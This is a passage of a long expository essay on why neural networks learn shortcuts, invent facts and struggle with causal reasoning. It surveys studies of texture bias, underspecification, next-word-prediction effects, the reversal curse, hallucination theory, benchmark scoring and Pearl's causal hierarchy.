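Suppose that a network has to tell cows from camels, and that every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. In a much simplified network, two signals make up a score, and a positive score means "cow":

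score = background weight × background signal + shape weight × shape signal

Let grass give a background signal of 3 and sand −3, while a cow's outline gives a shape signal of 1 and a camel's −1. The background signal is stronger because colour fills most of the picture and takes little processing to detect, whereas an outline has to be pieced together from many edges. Training then goes as follows:

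1. Both weights start at zero, so every photograph scores 0 and the network gives "cow" and "camel" equal probability.
2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies. The background weight therefore grows three times as fast as the shape weight.
3. By the time the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, a cow on grass scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which the usual formula converts to a 99.3% probability of "cow".
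4. The remaining errors are tiny, so the weights hardly change from then on.
5. A cow on a beach scores 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and the network is 98% sure that it is a camel.

Both signals predicted the label perfectly, so the loss itself did not favor the background. The stronger signal removed most of the error before the weaker one had much influence. The opposite mistake also happens. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a green, hilly landscape without any animals "a herd of grazing sheep".

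A few training photographs of cows on sand would help, because the network's large errors on them would gradually raise the shape weight relative to the background weight. But a large network may memorize these exceptions instead. Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same way would not change the proportion of cows that stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large data sets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

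### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the cow example, training leads to the background rule every time, but in other cases several rules do equally well and chance decides between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification is a practical form of underdetermination, since it concerns only the rules that a given procedure finds.

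They illustrate the problem with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.3 a day with a recovery rate of 0.1 gives the same early curve as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, because the difference is 0.2 in both cases. No amount of early case data can therefore distinguish the two epidemics, but in the standard model the first eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 68%.

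D'Amour and colleagues then trained sets of networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks in one set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated ones. Networks that screened photographs of the eye for diabetic damage did equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

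If two networks with the same design, data and test score fail in different places, nobody could have deduced those places from the design and the data. This is a problem for the claim that the failures were foreseeable. A critic could still have foreseen that the test score would not show where each network fails.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also be extremely accurate without having found the principle behind its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, including in systems not in its training data.

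Newton's law of gravitation would produce those predictions, but so would other rules. If a planet moves in a circle and covers the same angle θ between observations, then, measuring positions from the Sun,

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

This is exactly right for every circular orbit. But if it were read as a law of force, it would make the Sun's pull increase with distance and need a different constant for each planet. In Newton's law, the pull is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and the same constant works for every planet.

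To find out what their network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the force in other cases. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was complicated, had no physical meaning, and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb specific to its task. Leading language models of 2025 did no better at predicting forces from a few examples, even though their training text contained Newton's law many times.

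The experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has found the underlying law. It does not rule out that the network held some of the relevant information in its weights but failed to apply it to a new task. It is also debatable whether the orbit rule was a shortcut. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and his description was good enough for an astronomer who only wanted to predict where Mars would be next month.

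### Recognizing things by their overall shape

Image recognition provides the most evidence about which rules networks learn, and researchers have changed their minds about what it shows. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape, much as people are.

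Geirhos, Bethge and their colleagues then made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the silhouette of a cat filled in with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people almost always answered "cat", but four image classifiers tended to label it "elephant". The two findings are compatible, since a network can detect shape and still rely on texture when the two cues conflict.

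In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they tested people and more than 200 networks of widely varying design and training on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Some were patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with many small objects side by side, which preserved internal details but destroyed the usual overall shape.

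No network fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that AI identified as a "crossword puzzle".

Another experiment from 2026 gives an idea of how large such gaps can be. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture. Five leading networks named the object that supplied the outline in 35% of trials and the one that supplied the texture in 27%. People got 87% right when asked about the shape and 56% when asked about the texture. The tests differed because such networks can't be instructed to attend to shape. Still, the networks gave neither answer in almost 40% of trials, so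 a preference for texture accounts for only some of their errors.

The *iScience* results fit the shortcut explanation, but comparing people with already trained networks cannot confirm it. People see many silhouettes in shadows, road signs and cartoons, while collections of training photographs may contain few. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the study's leading explanation is training on large, passive data sets in which textures reliably go with labels. Testing this explanation requires changing how the networks are trained.

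### Does changing the training help?

Several groups have changed the training data, with mixed results. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely less on texture, but it did not enable them to judge shape as well as people do. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, people scored 89% on a test of three-dimensional shape, and standard convolutional networks scored 70%. Networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape scored 68%, so blocking one shortcut apparently did not lead them to learn the intended rule.

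A more thorough change worked better. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), presented at a conference that May, describes networks trained on sequences of images from different viewpoints, together with information about the viewer's movement. These networks were the first to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. A texture looks much the same from any angle, but predicting how an object will look from the other side requires some information about its shape.

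Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the networks' design is at fault and that more data will not fix it. On this view, a purely feed-forward convolutional network, which passes information through its layers once, builds its answer from small local patterns and cannot relate distant parts of a picture well. Such networks may usually behave this way, but Doshi (2025) found that further training could teach standard ones to join separate edges into a contour, as people do. This finding weakens Kayyam's claim but does not refute it, because a contour is not a whole object.

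*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) suggests that a network's design and training both affect how well it recognises whole shapes. Each pair of pictures in its test shows two different objects made from the same square patches, such as a wolf and an elephant made from the same 16. A network that only counts patches cannot tell the two pictures apart. The 86 networks tested varied greatly in how well they did, and the best were transformers that had learned from unlabelled images or from images paired with text.

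Better training has removed particular shortcuts outside vision too. Including intermediate steps in the examples did this for György and colleagues' logic network. Robots trained in simulation often fail in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulator, and Geirhos and colleagues report that varying the simulated colours, textures and lighting helps a lot. These successes count against the idea that learning from data inevitably leads to shortcuts. They are less reassuring when an engineer doesn't know which shortcut to look for, as Amazon found when it removed the names.

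### What makes a rule unintended

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the star and moon pictures indicates that shape matters and location does not. The designers know this because they know what the network is for. Sometimes they would prefer a rule that people do not use, such as in a medical system meant to notice what doctors miss.

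If a shortcut is by definition a rule that works on familiar cases and fails on changed ones, then "networks fail on changed cases because they learn shortcuts" is true of any network that passes its ordinary test and fails a changed one. The claim explains a failure only when someone can identify the rule independently of that failure.

Researchers examined a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. They found that it could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. If a third of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and only one in a hundred of another's, knowing the hospital is a good basis for guessing the diagnosis. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the network's advantage at the hospitals where it was trained will shrink if all the hospitals have the same rate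 of pneumonia.

Other shortfalls fit the definition to varying degrees. Marcus's copying network fits it fully, because its rule worked for every even number and failed for odd ones. A network that treats a correlated gene as a cause makes a related mistake, but more varied measurements may not correct it. An invented date of birth fits less well, because there may be no rule that would have given the right date. A model with fixed weights will forget a user's correction whether or not it has learned any shortcuts.

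### Shortcuts in people and animals

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that animals and people, like machines, learn shortcuts. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour. Students who learn a chapter by rote can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject, and essay questions are better at revealing whether they understand it.

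If people take shortcuts and still have general intelligence, taking shortcuts cannot by itself rule out general intelligence. A defender of the common-cause claim could reply that people depend on shortcuts less. For example, people recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings, but an unfamiliar background affects them much less than it affects a network. This is a difference of degree, and observing it does not reveal its cause.

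Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, hope that a common cause will allow a common remedy. They mapped which units in a network tend to become active together and looked for loops in the map. Networks trained on images deliberately corrupted with hidden patterns had measurably different loops from networks trained on clean images, and they report that the same method can identify networks biased by gender. This could be a useful way to detect shortcuts, but even if one method detects both faults, the same remedy may not fix both.

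Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to four ingredients: the network's design, its training data, its loss function and the way training adjusts the weights. An engineer can block a shortcut by changing just one of them. A convolutional design prevents the network from using location, and training images with varied backgrounds make grass a poor predictor of cows. The usual loss lets a network stop learning once it has found any adequate rule, but a modified loss can force it to use all the available information. Shortcut learning is therefore better understood as several causes leading to similar failures than as a single factor that an engineer could remove.

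## The training task as the cause

What a network learns also depends on its training task, which is what its developers score it on during training. In pretraining, a language model's task is to predict the next word. Its users mostly want something else, such as a sorted list, a decoded message or a date. If this mismatch causes failures, people should be able to predict some of them by thinking carefully about the training task.

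*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The method comes from biology and psychology, where a trait can be explained by the pressures that shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. The same reasoning can explain faults such as human back pain, which occurs partly because the spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs. McCoy and colleagues looked for faults in language models that come from being trained to predict the next word.

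### From next-word prediction to particular mistakes

Suppose that someone asks a model to decode a message. Bayes' rule splits the probability of each possible answer into two factors:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. In a simple cipher, only one answer fits. The first factor is zero for all the others, so how common they are shouldn't matter. But a network that has learned the cipher from examples estimates the first factor imperfectly. It gives some wrong answers a little more than zero, and a very common wrong answer can then score higher than the right one.

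One of the researchers' test sentences ended in "a bridge of their owl". The cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns "owl" into "bjy". Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence, and that the network puts the chance of "bjy" at 90% if the word was "owl" and at 2% if it was "own". Then

"own" : "owl" = 0.02 × 1,000 : 0.9 × 1 ≈ 22 : 1

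and the network gets the word wrong. With more practice at the cipher, the 2% might fall to 0.01%. The ratio would then be about 1 to 9, and the network would get it right. (These probabilities are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own".) McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that a good predictor of text should behave roughly as if it did.

The argument led to three predictions. Models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They should also do better on tasks that are common in their training text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. How common the question is should matter too, but less often.

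### Ciphers, lists and counting

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, on eleven tasks. To vary how likely the answers were, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones, and finally shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy on some of the tasks was as follows:

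| Task | Common version or likely answer | Rare version or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 letters | 51% (ordinary sentences) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% (ordinary sentences) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Decode ordinary sentences | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Join one letter from each of seven words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
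| Multiply and add | 33% (× 9/5, + 32) | 0% (× 7/5, + 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

People use a shift of 1 to explain ciphers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and members of online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for those three shifts, but less than 3% for each of the other 22. A person who can decode a shift of 1, by contrast, can also decode a shift of 2. The multiplication in the left-hand column converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the one in the right-hand column has no particular use.

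Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the argument. It decoded "their names were chanted" as "their names were changed". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it once replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When a model can hardly tell which answer fits the input, its output depends almost entirely on the second factor, how probable the text is, and famous quotations are very probable.

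The right answers in the counting test are numbers, some of which are much more common in writing than others. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29. Over lists of 1 to 100 words, its accuracy was more closely related to how common the right number was (rank correlation 0.84) than to how long the list was (0.70). *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models, whose accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten.

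These predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, for instance if GPT-4 had decoded every shift equally well. They are only partly an example of foresight, because the researchers published them together with the results, and others had already linked accuracy in arithmetic and factual recall to how often the material appears in training text. The predictions also fit one result badly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents.

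### A model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had also trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought. This was the closest thing to a controlled change of training task. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. The model joined the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and the second letters with 99.9%. The difference came back on harder versions of some tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". o1 was also still more accurate when the answer was likely. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write a longer chain of thought when the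 answer was unlikely.

McCoy and colleagues regard both results as support for their approach, because training for reasoning improved the reasoning and the effects of next-word prediction persisted. That is reasonable, but an account that predicts both improvement and persistence is hard to refute unless it also predicts how much of each. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, since o1 differed from the earlier models in writing out its steps before answering, and chain-of-thought prompting had already made GPT-4 much better at ciphers.

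The accuracies are now out of date. Far more capable models have replaced o1, and a model that can run programs can decode any shift with a few lines of code. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. They said only that some versions of the tasks would be harder than others, not that models could not do them.

McCoy and colleagues also concede that next-word prediction may not be necessary for either effect. They write that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The second effect is then hard to distinguish from needing too many examples, since a rare task is one with few examples. People show some of the same tendencies, though McCoy and colleagues suspect they show them less. They did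 not give people the same tests.

### Facts learned in one direction

The training task also affects which facts a model can retrieve. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught, but may be unable to answer who taught Aristotle. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. This may be because the model is trained to predict each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but never requires the model to produce "Plato" from "Aristotle".

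The same model can usually answer the reversed question if the sentence is in its input. So it can reverse a relation, and its weights hold the fact, but it fails to combine the two. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider failure at latent learning, which means picking up information that is useless for the current task but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments of the 1920s to 1940s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they were hungry or thirsty later. Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that networks mostly lack this ability when they learn by adjusting their weights.

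One test of the idea used small transformers trained from scratch. One data set contained 4,096 codebooks, each with its own way of turning 40 symbols into others. Some training documents listed a codebook's full definition, some showed messages encoded with it, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few of the symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The network learned to recite the definitions. It could encode those few symbols when the definition was in its input, but otherwise its accuracy on them was close to zero.

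A second data set described relations among about 1,000 imaginary things, such as "X contains Y". The network trained on 20,000 such statements and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. Its accuracy on the 200 held-out reversals was again close to zero, so even thousands of examples of facts stated both ways did not lead it to store the remaining facts both ways.

Lampinen and colleagues then placed a few earlier training documents, including at least one relevant one, in the network's input. The network then did very well on both tests. In a third experiment, agents learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, then had to find the other five, which they had often passed. Giving the agents records of earlier trips helped significantly, but they still found the new objects much less often than the familiar ones.

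Next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because the failure also appeared in agents that learned by reinforcement learning. Those agents had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they were not simply discarding information they did not need. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the cause is more general. Training changes the weights to improve performance on the task at hand, and nothing pushes the network to store the same information in a form that suits a different task.

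If they are right, one factor links the reversal curse to several other failures, such as being unable to combine facts from two documents or to recall in one language a fact learned in another. Retrieval also comes close to meeting the test for a common cause, since adding it improved results on quite different tasks. But retrieval changes the network's input, not its training task, and its benefit depended on how the network had been trained. When no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, retrieval raised accuracy on the reversed facts to only about 12%.

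The results also overstate what a practical system would gain, because the researchers picked the relevant documents themselves, while a real system has to find them among millions. Developers can instead generate extra training text that states each fact in several ways, if they can guess which ways will matter.

The failure is also only partial. In one study, models were trained on separate statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues think a chain of associations may explain this, and note that such successes are usually infrequent. In their own experiments, networks without retrieval reversed facts fairly well when similar things had similar properties. They present latent learning as one kind of generalization that current training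 achieves poorly, and accept that networks manage many others.

### Why fitting text produces invented facts

In most of McCoy and colleagues' tests, it made little difference how common a question was, but it made a large difference when they asked for the birthdays of public figures. They had expected this, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly released model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

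Their explanation starts with a base model, which has only been pretrained. Suppose the training text contains a million true statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses such "singletons" to estimate what is missing. Because 20% of the statements are singletons, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday has not appeared. Birthdays follow no pattern, so even the best possible model can only guess those people's birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

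A model with a perfect memory would get every once-mentioned birthday right, but it would still have no information about the people who never appeared in the data, and better sample efficiency would not help with them. The 20% is therefore not the share of once-mentioned birthdays that the model forgets.

A model could avoid the error by answering "unknown", but pretraining penalises this. Text that begins "Her birthday is" nearly always continues with a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9 on the actual date. If it gives "unknown" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is ln 36,500 ≈ 10.5. Training therefore moves the model towards giving a date about as often as the text does.

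Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. With 99% probability over the random facts and training examples,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the gap between how often the model gives answers of a certain probability and how often those answers occur in the text. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

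With s = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%. With a million examples it is only 8%, so the rule that a base model's error rate is at least the share of singletons holds only approximately, and only with a great deal of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight by describing a calibrated model whose error rate is only slightly higher than s.

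The result follows from a more general one about judging whether statements are true. In the test used, half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods, and a statement counts as judged "true" if the base model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from corrections like those above, the model generates falsehoods at a rate at least twice its error rate on this test. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones.

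The proof does not depend on the type of network or on predicting one word at a time. It applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text, and McCoy and colleagues blame this same broad kind of training for the preference for likely answers. But the theorem explains a failure that was already well known. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave an earlier version of the bound, mentions lawyers whom a court had already fined $5,000 over invented cases.

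Not all false statements have this source. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although its input contained all the information it needed. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since the related reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and got the right answer. Other causes they list include errors in the training text, questions unlike those in training, and problems too hard for any computer to solve.

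### Tests that reward guessing

Despite the title of their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts are "inevitable only for base models". Someone could easily build a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never invent facts, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, so it is consistent with the theorem.

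*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a stricter result in an abstract setting, where a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must produce more. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection of languages for which no generator can achieve a lower rate, even if it produces only a small part of the language. The proof constructs these collections for the purpose, so it does not give a minimum error rate for a chatbot answering questions about birthdays.

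Developers could therefore train a base model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this seldom happens because the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

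They propose that test instructions include a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Answering then has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 for a model that is 80% sure, which should decline, and 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 for one that is 95% sure, which should answer. They would add this rule to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for invented facts has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

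Two months later the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and has no penalty for declining. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, so nearly all gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

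hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, so a model that knows little can have a lower rate than one that knows a lot.

In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models differed widely. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. On the firm's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a rate of 4%. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. Between the two reports the firm dropped questions that had become too easy. This should affect the rate much less than it affects accuracy, because the rate ignores correct answers.

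Large language models all begin with much the same pretraining task, so that task cannot explain why one guesses on 51% of such questions and another on 4%. Developers' later choices evidently matter a great deal. Rates can also change quickly within one company. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, guessed on 92% and was only modestly less accurate, according to Artificial Analysis, so Astra's lower rate came mainly from declining to answer more often.

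The falling rates are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives but do not establish it. When GPT-5.5 was still the most accurate model, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 17%. But companies do not publish enough about their training to show why one model declines to answer more often than another, and GPT-6 Astra still guessed about half the time on a test that penalizes guessing.

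A low rate is not always better, either. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same leaderboard with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% are wrong. That is more than half of the questions it fails to get right. Declining all of those would make it safer for a user who cannot check the answers. But a model might have an equally low rate while declining half of the questions it could have answered, which would make it much less useful.

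## Watching without intervening as the cause

Changing the training task can make a model invent fewer facts, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that it makes no difference for questions about cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that nobody can infer the effects of an action from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data", let alone what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He concluded that systems that only fit observations could not be the basis of human-level AI.

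### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | Activity | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y would have followed x \| x′ and y′ happened) |

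do(x) means that somebody sets X to the value x, overriding whatever normally determines it. A shop's records may show an association, such as that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too. The shop can't learn from them what would happen if it doubled the price of toothpaste, because past price rises may have happened under different conditions. Under Pearl's rule, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

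### Two coins

Imagine two worlds. In the first, X is the result of a fair coin toss, and Y copies X 90% of the time. In the second, a hidden coin sets X, and Y copies the hidden coin 90% of the time. An observer who sees only X and Y gets the same figures in both:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

Now somebody forces X to be 1. In the first world Y still copies X, but in the second it goes on copying the hidden coin, which is as likely to be 0 as 1:

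first world: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

second world: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A million more observations would only measure the same four percentages more precisely. This problem is worse than the one with the oatmeal, which tasting the last two kinds of bowl would have solved. A preference for simple rules doesn't solve it either, since a learner that assumes there is no hidden coin will be wrong whenever there is one. But ten experiments would probably be enough to tell the two worlds apart. If somebody sets X to 1 ten times and Y comes up 1 nine of those times, that result is about 40 times as probable in the first world as in the second.

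Mistaking one kind of world for the other can be dangerous. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe an imaginary drug in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if every patient took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease, and the drug saves all of them and none of the others. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so they have mostly been giving it to the patients it saves.

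Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open. In one population, half the patients recover with or without a treatment and the other half die either way. In another, half recover only with the treatment and half only without it. A randomized trial would find a 50% recovery rate among treated and untreated patients in both populations. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first population, and would have lived without the treatment in the second.

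### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are the rule. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every system of causes and effects, complete knowledge of one level leaves some facts at the next level undetermined. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Associations among a system's variables never determine the effects of every intervention on it. If the variables are related, the proof constructs a second system with the same observations, in which a single hidden factor sets every variable, as the hidden coin does. If they are unrelated, the proof adds an effect that doesn't change the observations. The theorem covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It holds for any learner, regardless of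 computing power.

The theorem is about observations without further assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not make causal inference impossible. Suppose that the drug records also show who has the natural resistance, and that resistance is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who survives. A statistician can then work out the effect of giving everyone the drug without running a trial, by taking the survival rate among drug-takers in each group and weighting it by the size of the group:

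P(survive | do(drug)) = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

The same sum for withholding the drug gives 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.4. Both answers are right, assuming nothing else influences both prescription and survival. Pearl notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption in a three-variable case like this. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes such assumptions as restricting attention to some of the possible causal models, which is also how an inductive bias works.

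Under the theorem, a network trained on observations can still get some interventions right if its design happens to supply the right assumptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information observations can leave out. It concludes that, in the worst case, training on observations can fail to produce competence about interventions; ordinary cases may be easier.

### Text is not raw observation

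Pearl wrote his critique in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT was released. He said that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

By 2023 Pearl had changed his mind about part of the argument. He told his co-author Dana Mackenzie that he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie, 2023). A medical article may report a randomized trial, and a history book may discuss what would have happened if a general had waited, so a model that reads them receives information from all three levels.

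Pearl asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. Its first response was a warning that shooting people is dangerous, but after several prompts it produced the answer that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. The puzzle comes from a 2018 book by Pearl and Mackenzie, so the training text may have included the answer. Pearl thought ChatGPT would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculation with the same causal structure.

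*Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes later, more systematic tests by Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research and colleagues. Language models gave correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones about events. These scores don't distinguish answers a model worked out from answers it had seen in training.

In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu argue that models like GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but left his theory of causation intact. That seems right, though some writers still use the criticism in its older form. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), for example, cites Pearl's views to support the claim that language models cannot learn causal relations.

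Pearl now makes a narrower claim. He told The Peterman Post that language models do not break his rule, because they are trained on data that doctors and other authors have already interpreted. He proposed a harder test, in which a system would get raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, run some experiments, and have to do science without articles from the internet. He doubted that current models could pass. In January 2026, on the podcast Making Sense with Sam Harris (*AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, 2026), he still maintained that more data and computing would not be enough for general intelligence.

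His test would show whether a system can discover causes nobody has written about. But most people could not pass it, since scientists also learn most of what they know from books and teachers. Pearl answers that people are born with a causal template and a drive to control their surroundings. For example, a baby in a crib bangs its toys until it finds out that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't.

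### Learning to experiment by reading

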